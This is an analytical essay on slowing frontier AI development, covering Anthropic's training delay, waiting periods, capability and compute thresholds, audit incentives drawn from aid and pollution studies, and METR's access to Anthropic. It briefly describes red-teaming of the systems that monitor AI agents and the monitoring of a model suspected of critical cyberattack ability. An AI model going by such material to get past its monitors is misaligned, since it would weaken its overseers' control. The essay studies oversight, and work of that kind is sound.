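On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay that is a good test of these questions. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called for laws to slow AI development and described steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says the company could extend the delay if progress by January was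 unsatisfactory.

The first difficulty is knowing when the training would otherwise have started. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. In the comments, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be risky because an employee might expose it. That is some reassurance, but a dated training schedule, given to an auditor before the company decided on the delay, would be much better evidence.

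Suppose the delay was real and lasted exactly six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. It mainly loses the help that the new model would have given them. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would have made research 7 per cent faster. Going without it for 42 days then sets research back by 42 × 0.07, or about three days.

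Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into more capable ones. Although this is shorter than a six-week delay, its modelled effect is larger because the wait recurs with every such model. Anthropic would also lose more research during each wait as models improved. If a new model would have doubled the speed of research, each 14-day wait would lose the equivalent of 14 days of work at the old speed.

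Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a rough estimate for limiting capability research to 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027.

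| Measure | Modelled delay | Delayed event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
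| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent limit on capability research | About a year | Very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

The figures are much less certain than they look. Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as medians of wide distributions, and thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume the wait continues throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. All the estimates come from the same group or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The group also favours much stronger measures, including a pause in AI research, though it welcomed Anthropic's steps.

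The model also measures only when capabilities arrive. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that could be valuable even if the next model's abilities arrive almost on schedule. And a long delay would do little good if the security work went badly. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by publishing what it had to finish before training began and whether it finished it.

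Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. This is a fair measure of what Anthropic might be giving up, but not of how much time the world gains. Even a large sacrifice by one company can gain the world little time, especially if its rivals carry on.

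If the AI Futures Project is right, the sacrifice may also be smaller than it appears, because a company that keeps doing research through the delay would lose only a few days of technical progress. It could still lose up to six weeks of sales from the new model, which may matter a great deal in a close race.

For a waiting period, the baseline is when the clock starts. Suppose a 14-day clock starts when the first usable version of a model is ready, and the company trains the model for another three weeks. The wait ends before the final version exists, so the rule might not delay that version at all. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor and use that version only for safety tests until a set number of days after filing.

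The proposal also compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait. If it used the company's most recent model instead, the company could avoid the rule entirely by making a series of improvements, each too small to count. An auditor would still need to know how the company was using all of its computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company could otherwise break almost any such rule, including a delay, on machines that nobody was effectively monitoring.

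## Thresholds that trigger action

A threshold commitment requires a company to act only once a measurement passes a stated level, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model, whatever it can do. A threshold commitment has four parts: the quantity measured, the level that triggers action, the judge who decides whether the quantity has passed that level, and the action the company must then take.

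The table breaks down one threshold from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and a simple legal rule of the kind found in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI.

| Part | OpenAI, "Critical" cyberattack ability | Anthropic, AI research | Rule based on training size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What a model can do to well-defended computer systems | The pace of AI progress | Arithmetic operations used in training |
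| Level | Attacking many such systems through unknown flaws, without human help | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | 10^26 |
| Judge | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Anthropic | The developer, from its own records |
| Action | Safeguards while the model is still in development | Security research, closer monitoring and reports on risk | Publishing a safety framework |

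OpenAI's threshold is based on a model's abilities, which are closely related to the danger but hard to measure. The legal rule is based on the number of operations used in training, which a developer can count fairly precisely and even plan in advance, but a large number of operations is not dangerous in itself. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, points out that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations. If the evaluations are poor, the company may take the promised action too late or not at all.

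### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, hoping that thresholds would help people agree about risk. Once a model crossed a threshold, the company could add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology, where its models now pass most of the quick tests.

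Passing a test can stop being informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and that a model with this ability passes a quick quiz 95 per cent of the time. How much a pass should raise the 20 per cent estimate depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

| Result of the quiz | Chance of danger if 10% of harmless models pass | Chance of danger if 90% of harmless models pass |
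|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 21% |
| Fail | 1% | 11% |

As models learn more biology in general, even harmless ones pass, so a pass barely changes the 20 per cent estimate. A fail would still be somewhat reassuring, but almost no model fails.

Laboratory trials are more informative, but stronger models exist by the time the trials end. If a trial shows that the older model can help novices, that is still useful, because the newer models almost certainly can too. But a finding that the older model doesn't help is only weak evidence that the newer ones won't, so slow trials can rarely rule out a danger.

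A safety margin is one way to handle the uncertainty. Anthropic's early policy specified a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold, so that the company would act before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the number with a more general requirement because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how big the buffer should be.

### The reward for not declaring

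When a company's model is in the zone of ambiguity, the action the company has promised affects whether it declares the threshold crossed. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Crossing the next threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that its model had crossed it.

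A company can avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold without anyone lying. Suppose five of its experts put the chance that the model has crossed it at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 75 per cent. The company could defend any of these estimates. It might choose the middle one if declaring would cost it little, but if declaring would cost a year of sales, managers may start to find the reasoning behind the lowest estimate more persuasive. They may also order fewer tests, because tests could reveal a danger that the company would have to declare.

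If the argument is right, a harsher consequence can weaken a threshold commitment. But the argument is about incentives, and Williams and Freund document no case of Anthropic hiding a crossing. The argument also suited Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause in the same revision. A company could instead respond to the incentive by keeping the harsh consequence and letting an outsider decide when the model has crossed the threshold.

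### Acting before anyone is sure

Another response is a precautionary rule, under which the company must act unless it can show that its model is safely below the threshold. Anthropic adopted a version of this in October 2024, when it began requiring a positive case that its models were far enough from each threshold. This removes the incentive to run fewer tests, because a company with less evidence has a weaker case for not acting.

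In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly protect against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger security for the model's weights. The company says it adds these safeguards as a precaution while it is still uncertain whether a model has passed the threshold.

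Precaution is easiest when the action is cheap. If an action costs *c* and prevents harm of *h* from a dangerous model, it is worth taking when the chance of danger exceeds

*c* / *h*

Suppose a dangerous model would cause 20 units of harm. Safeguards that cost 1 unit are worth adding when the chance of danger is above 5 per cent, but a long pause that costs 10 is worth it only above 50 per cent. Most of the harm, however, would fall on people outside the company. If the company would bear only a tenth of it, the company would add the safeguards only above 50 per cent and would never choose the pause, even if it were certain that the model was dangerous.

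This may be why precaution worked for ASL-3, which Anthropic says it could implement at reasonable cost. It expects later levels to be much harder. RAND, a research organisation, judged in a report that security able to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later levels so that it could easily comply, which would have made compliance hollow from the start, but decided that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

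The precautionary approach also has a drawback for the public, who may never learn whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic found that, because it was uncertain itself, it had only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. A company could at least publish how likely it thinks it is that the model has crossed the threshold, and why.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. Its framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

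On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes several days of internal tests, followed by a decision the night before the announcement. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

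OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) confirms that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

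OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the evidence about Astra and the hack of Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. Neither announcement confirmed a Critical rating, so the pause should not be described as following one. The threshold probably contributed to the pause, but the hack might have caused one anyway. The threshold's clearest effect is the additional monitoring of Astra, which OpenAI introduced after deciding that the model might be Critical.

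The case still supports precautionary triggers, because OpenAI took expensive steps within days, without waiting for proof. But the framework did not specify how long a pause should last or what would end it, so outsiders can't tell whether two weeks was enough.

### Twice the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to measure than those for biology or hacking. It is meant to identify when AI dramatically speeds up its own development, because every other danger could then arrive much sooner.

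Under the version in force from July 2026, there are two ways to meet the threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

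Doubling the pace is more demanding than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Fitting two such years of progress into one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

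The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, merged them in February 2026, and changed the definition again in April and July. A model reached the lower level if it could do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Williams and Freund note that when the company removed this level, it also dropped a promise to explain, once a model reached that level, how it had made the risks acceptable.

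The July change addresses a case that staff had debated, in which AI tools double the pace of research but other sources of progress slow so much that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration later. The reasoning is sensible, although the tools would be just as powerful as those that did cross it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

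Outsiders also found it difficult to tell whether a threshold had been crossed. METR, an independent evaluator with access to confidential data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

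On 10 November Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's investor filing, which attributes the decision to the company's expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not to its observations of current models. A day earlier, in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

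The July policy attaches fairly mild consequences to this threshold. Anthropic has to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review. It has to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. This fits the argument about incentives, since the company declared the threshold met after easing the requirements that would follow. But its models were also improving quickly, and we can't tell from a single case which explanation is right.

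### Forecasts as triggers

A threshold that depends only on observation can trigger very late. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January and the company measures it as an average over the past twelve months. By the end of June the average is only 1.5 times the old pace, and it does not reach 2 until the end of December. By then, the company has made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

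Because Anthropic's wording is "observe or expect", a forecast of a doubling can trigger the action before the doubling is observed, but a low forecast can't cancel an observed doubling. Including forecasts therefore doesn't make the threshold easier for a company to avoid.

A threshold based on what managers expect gives the company more control over timing. Outsiders can't see those expectations, so the company could keep claiming to expect 1.9 times the old pace until it was convenient to cross the threshold. It might also want to cross early, because faster progress is a danger to the public but may be good news for investors, and Anthropic announced its decision in a document written for them. A false statement in such a document can bring legal penalties, which gives some protection, but it is hard to prove that someone did not expect what they said they expected.

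Forecasts would be harder to game if the company gave them to an outsider in advance, with probabilities and dates. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a doubling happened, a company that had given it a 10 per cent chance would score 0.81, while one that had given it a 70 per cent chance would score 0.09. One bad score could be bad luck, so the company could also forecast each new model's test results, which would show much sooner whether it regularly underestimates them.

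### Why 10^26 operations means less each year

Counting training operations avoids most of these disputes, because a model's total is either above 10^26 or below it. However, as developers find more efficient ways to train models, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The table assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example.

| Years after the rule starts | Operations needed to match the original 10^26 model |
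|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 33 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 11 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, a developer could use less than 4 per cent of the operations to build a model as capable as the one that worried the lawmakers, and the rule would not apply to it.

This has already happened to some extent. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A reader replying to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the limit.

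Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs had left the Hugging Face hack outside regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has proposed 10^25 since June. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but only about one year if efficiency gains come twice as fast.

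The number of operations can also overstate a model's ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A threshold based on operations may therefore catch a large, inefficient model and miss a smaller, more capable one.

It is still useful as a first filter. A regulator could use a low limit to decide which developers must run tests, then use the results to decide which safeguards they need. The limit would have to fall over time, which would gradually bring in smaller developers. Outsiders would also need access to the developers' records, because companies usually keep these numbers secret. Before Anthropic published its own numbers, outside estimates had generally been too high.

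Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. A company would cross each limit only after it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so they would not weaken this limit as they weaken a limit on operations. But Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A company at the limit could therefore still use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable.

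### Moving the poverty line

The World Bank sets an international poverty line and counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than that amount a day, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. As prices rise, a dollar buys less, so the Bank has to raise the line to keep its meaning the same. Lawmakers would have to lower a limit on training operations to keep its meaning the same.

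| Year of revision | New line | Effect on the number of extremely poor people |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $1.25 | The estimate for 2000 rose from about 1,170 million to 1,665 million |
| 2015 | $1.90 | Little change |
| 2022 | $2.15 | Little change |
| 2025 | $3.00 | The estimate for 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million |

The figures for 2000 are the ones Pogge used before and after the revision. Although nobody had become poorer, the estimate grew by 42 per cent, mainly because new surveys had found higher prices in poor countries than economists had assumed. The 2025 increase happened mainly because poor countries had raised their own national poverty lines, on which the Bank bases the international one.

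Readers can still follow progress despite these revisions, because the Bank also recalculates the figures for earlier years. An AI company could do the same, although this is an inference from the Bank's practice. Whenever it redefined a threshold, it would judge its older models by the new definition and its newest model by the old one. For example, readers could then see whether the models Anthropic had in November 2026 would also have crossed its 2024 and 2025 thresholds.

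### Just under the line

Any line also gives too much weight to small changes near it. Suppose five people live on $2.90 a day and another five on $1.00, and a government has $1.00 a day to share among five of the ten.

| Who receives the money | People below $3.00 | Total shortfall from $3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | $10.50 |
| The five on $2.90 | 5 | $10.00 |
| The five on $1.00 | 10 | $9.50 |

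Helping the better-off group halves the official number of poor people, while helping the poorest leaves that number unchanged but reduces the total shortfall by twice as much. A government that wants good publicity would therefore help people just below the poverty line.

An AI company has a reason to keep its models just below a threshold. If the threshold on a dangerous-skills test is 50 per cent, a model that scores 49 is hardly safer than one that scores 51, but the company might avoid months of extra work. Outsiders can check whether scores cluster just below the threshold. If the threshold had no influence, models close to it should fall on either side about equally often. With 12 such models, the chance that 10 or more would fall below it is only about 2 per cent. But developers might also choose similar training budgets for ordinary business reasons, so clustering justifies an investigation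 but doesn't prove gaming.

Anthropic does not seem to have kept most Claude models below 10^26 operations just to avoid the limit. Many used considerably fewer, and a company trying to stay under the limit would have little reason to ask for a lower one. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the proposed limit of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

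## Who measures, and what they gain from a good result

A company that wants to keep a model below a threshold can make the model weaker or measure it in a way that gives a lower score. The second option is easier, and if the company does the measuring itself, outsiders will rarely notice. Development aid offers good evidence of how far self-measurement can distort results, because household surveys sometimes give researchers a second count of something officials have already counted.

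### Twenty dollars for each extra child

In the early 2000s GAVI, an alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments counted the children themselves. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) used household surveys to estimate independently how many children had received the three doses. It covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, including 51 that received the payments.

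| The 51 paid countries, up to 2006 | Official reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| GAVI's payments | $290 million (paid) | $150 million (due) |

Based on the survey figures, GAVI paid almost twice what it owed. The survey estimate is uncertain, but even its upper end, 9.2 million children, is far below the official count.

Poor records could produce this gap even without payments. A clinic may count a child twice, and a ministry with an old census may divide by too few children. Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the gap over time, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, and found that payments were associated with a larger gap. This is decent evidence that the payments increased the exaggeration, although GAVI did not choose countries at random. A further check would be to examine a vaccine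 that earned no payment, since poor records would inflate the counts for both vaccines, but payments would inflate only the count for the paid one. The study also found large gaps in the 1980s, during a UN campaign that set a vaccination target without paying per child, so a target may be enough to inflate the figures.

In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) found a similar pattern in schools. They compared official enrolment figures with 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. On average, enrolment rose about a third more in the official figures than in the surveys, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. In Kenya and Rwanda, the two sets of figures diverged around the time each government replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil.

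The timing suggests that schools exaggerated to get larger grants. But abolishing fees could also have led many children to enrol and then stop attending. In that case, head teachers may have reported enrolment honestly while parents told interviewers that their children were not in school. The study shows that official figures became less reliable when the funding changed, but not how much of the difference was deliberate.

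In the vaccine case, governments gave donors inflated figures, whereas in the school case, head teachers gave inflated figures to governments, which may have believed them. Similarly, if an AI company's teams earned bonuses for passing safety tests, its leaders could sincerely repeat inflated results to an auditor who interviewed only the leaders.

### Who may correct a country's figures

Countries and international bodies split the work of measuring progress on the SDGs. Each indicator has one or more custodian agencies, such as UNESCO or the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which collect the data and publish the global figures. An agency usually starts with national data, adjusts them so that countries are comparable, and may use a statistical model to fill gaps. The country can then check the result before publication, which statisticians call validation.

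Governments and agencies argue over both the adjustments and the models. In the best-known recent case, over a figure outside the SDGs, WHO estimated in May 2022 that India had 4.7 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, about ten times its official count of Covid deaths. The Indian government rejected the method.

Both sides in these disputes have a point. A model fills gaps partly with older data and data from similar countries, so its estimates may miss a government's recent improvements to its health service. But a government that can block an unwelcome figure is judging its own performance. IAEG-SDGs recommends giving priority to national data and making validation systematic. These recommendations favour the group's members, the national statistical offices, although staff from several custodian agencies also contributed to the review.

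Combining official reports with survey data doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. If an agency averages the official vaccination rate with a survey's rate, a ministry that adds 10 points to its own figure still raises the average by 5. Lim and colleagues found that WHO and UNICEF's published vaccination estimates, which drew on official reports, were also higher than the surveys supported.

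### Changing who hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting industrial plants must commission environmental audits, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the readings in unannounced "back-checks". In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

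Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. If the auditors were right about the 7 per cent, then 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report were also breaking the limit. That is 56 per cent, close to the 59 per cent for all plants, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report.

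Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Their plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.)

Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, so we can be much more confident that the new system caused these differences than that money caused the differences in the vaccine and school studies. But they tested the changes together, so it is unclear whether central payment would have worked without back-checks, which make a dishonest auditor more likely to be caught. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them. An honest audit of an AI company might change less if nobody could act on it.

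### What METR saw at Anthropic

AI developers often control more of the measurement than the plants did. A developer can choose the tests for its own model, grade the answers and decide how much of the report to publish. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit, review some of its risk reports before or after publication.

One of these reviews found weaknesses in a developer's assessment of its own model. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support this. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because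 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR published two versions of that review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. UN agencies and governments could handle some of their disputes the same way, by publishing both figures and explaining the difference.

In August METR began a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes data on two stages of training, the computing power for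 each area of research, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the limits on METR's access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main analysis of one index of test results gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. A company that did this analysis alone could have chosen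 almost any figure in that range and defended it.

Asking the staff would have produced a very different number. In informal polls, employees' average estimate was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Faster staff also still have to wait for their experiments to run.

### Just under two

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's threshold for AI research also uses the figure 2, so readers would naturally have taken the statement as reassurance.

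The private version was less reassuring, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic has a partial defence. Its best estimate was below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public sentence was not false, unlike the readings from Gujarat, but it was misleading in a similar way. Readers of the public report could not tell whether the estimate was just under the limit or well under it, and the two mean quite different things. They know now only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and allowed it to describe what it found.

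The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose that it had made redactions at Anthropic's request. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

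The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but that probably doesn't make it better. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review completely, though it did not use that right. Evaluators who see less confidential information have less to redact, so a commitment to cap the number of redactions would reward a company for showing them less.

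Even a heavily redacted report can be useful. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence. At the time, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days later it declared the threshold met.

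### What employee-like access has to include

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks, and in November included them among five principles for a future law.

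Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

People can dispute what "employee-like" means, just as they can with "robust" or "independent". A company could give an evaluator a desk and a badge but hold the important discussions elsewhere. The term should cover at least four things that a trusted employee on a research team can usually do.

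| What the evaluator can do | What may go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Search documents and logs without a separate request each time | The company learns what the evaluator suspects, and can refuse |
| Use unreleased models | The evaluator has to trust the company's own test results |
| Talk to staff in private | Staff give the official answer |
| See evidence before the company makes a decision | The findings arrive too late to change it |

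In other ways an evaluator should be unlike an employee, who has to keep the company's secrets and can be dismissed. An evaluator needs the right to publish its conclusions and to tell the public when the company has refused a request. The company should not be able to end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

Outsiders could judge the evaluators' access partly by its results. When a serious incident becomes public, they could ask whether the evaluators already knew about it. One incident the evaluators didn't know about might be bad luck, but several in a year would suggest that the company was keeping problems out of their view.

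Good access can make a small amount of work valuable. METR's *Updates* describes a project in March 2026 in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week project at OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several new ones. Neither company would have learned as much from three weeks of testing by outsiders with access only to its public products.

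### Secrets and security

Every outsider with access is another route for thieves and spies. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

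The risk of leaking secrets is a good reason for evaluators to work on the company's own machines, as the METR team at Anthropic does, so that secrets stay inside the company. It is a weaker reason to exclude evaluators altogether, because Anthropic employs thousands of people and six more under the same rules would add little to the risk.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Unlike with most trade secrets, the public also has an interest in keeping these details secret, because faster progress at rival companies could make everyone less safe. But a company with something embarrassing to hide would give the same reason, and readers can't see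 what it removed.

Someone who does not compete with Anthropic could read the full version. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain it. A second group of evaluators could also back-check the first, as in the Gujarat experiment. Back-checkers there could repeat readings from many plants, but an AI company publishes only a few risk reports a year, so sampling claims within a report would make more sense. Suppose a report makes 50 factual claims, five of them misleading. A second group that checks ten at random against the original records has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. It could then publish how many claims failed without revealing any of the secrets behind them.

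### Too few evaluators

Very few people can do this work well. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to monitor a company of Anthropic's size. Sending a team of six to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, slightly more than METR's entire staff.

More money should help, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. But a large consulting firm can supply many people who lack the right skills. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, points out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

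The shortage also makes Gujarat's system hard to copy. Assigning auditors at random prevents a plant from choosing a lenient one, but it makes no difference if only one auditor is qualified. For now, it may be more useful for a few good evaluators to examine several companies in the same way. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which each company provided access to its most capable internal models.

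### Depending on an invitation

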